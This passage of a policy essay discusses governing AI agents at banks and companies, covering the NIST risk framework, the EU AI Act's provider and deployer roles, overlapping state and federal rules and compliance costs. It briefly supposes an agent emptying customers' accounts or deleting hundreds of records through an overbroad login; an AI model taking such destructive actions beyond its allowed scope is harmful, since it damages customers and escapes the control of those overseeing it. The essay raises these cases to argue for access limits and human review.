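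Their own paper's criticism of British guidance suggests a way forward. They write that an agent can't go beyond its instructions and the tools it has, and that if it reads too much data, the developer failed to restrict its access. They are wrong about instructions, which an agent can misread or lose. But if tools and access do limit what an agent can do, an assessor can examine those limits without predicting each step, and the new entry under Map requires that examination.

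Osmond and Jego criticize the EU AI Act for separating the provider, who develops a system, too rigidly from the deployer, who uses it. They describe a deployer who takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The deployer has then created the dangerous part of the system, and they find no clear rule in the Act for what follows. The Act partly addresses this, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high risk, takes on the provider's duties. But that rule applies only to high-risk uses, so it probably wouldn't cover the company when it turned its assistant into an agent.

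Every addition for a single company's agents fits under Govern, Map, Measure or Manage, so no fifth function is needed. This supports the case for extending the existing framework. But the critics are right that the present text isn't enough, because a company could document its agent's purpose, test its model and write a shutdown plan without checking what the agent's login can delete. A supplement for agents could fix that by making the third column of the table explicit.

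The case for extending existing frameworks is much less convincing for risks that cross between organisations. Better internal paperwork at each bank won't reduce the banks' shared dependence on one model, and the company can't suspend someone else's agent by improving its own inventory. Those risks need a body with authority over more than one organisation, such as a regulator or the operator of a marketplace. Rewriting the NIST framework would do little to address them, since it would still be voluntary guidance for individual organisations.

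### What new rules could cost

More rules would add to the existing overlap between state and federal rules. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published its own risk tiers for examiners. The OCC has a different set for national banks. A banking group that owns both kinds of bank could run the same agent in both and find that it falls into two different tiers, as the company found when it tried two classification schemes.

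Regulators could avoid most of the duplicated work by agreeing on the facts they want, such as the agent's permissions, limits and test results, even if they use different risk tiers. The bank would then write one record, and each examiner could apply their own tiers to it.

New requirements could also require a lot of work on agents that can do little harm. Suppose the company has 200 agents, and a full record with tests takes three days for each, or 600 days in total. If 180 of them can only read ordinary internal documents and write drafts, the company could replace their separate records with one record for the platform that enforces this limit. That record might take ten days and the other 20 agents would take 60, for a total of 70. The saving is justified only if the platform actually enforces the limit, so the platform deserves more attention than any one of the 180 agents.

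Hsu and colleagues warn that if an agent causes serious harm at a bank before a shared framework exists, regulators will probably respond with rules that don't distinguish well between risky and harmless uses. For instance, if an agent emptied customers' accounts, a regulator might require outside validation for every agent, including the 180 that write drafts.

Any rule for "agents" also gives companies a reason to call their agents something else. Osmond and Jego note that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. A law that used this definition would not cover the company's single agent, even though it could still delete 500 records at a time. SR 26-2 creates the opposite incentive because it excludes agentic AI, so a bank could describe an ordinary credit model as agentic to avoid the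 guidance. The bank would gain little, because the guidance isn't enforceable, but the same exclusion in a binding rule would be worth exploiting.

A framework could classify systems by whether they can change anything outside themselves before a person reviews the change, rather than by whether they are called agents. This test would also cover payroll software, which pays thousands of people without anyone approving each payment. But a short assessment would be enough for payroll software, because it follows fixed steps that its developers can list and test. The full requirements would apply to systems that both make unreviewed changes and choose their own steps. If a supplier claims that a person reviews everything its product does, the buyer could plant errors and see whether the reviewer catches them.
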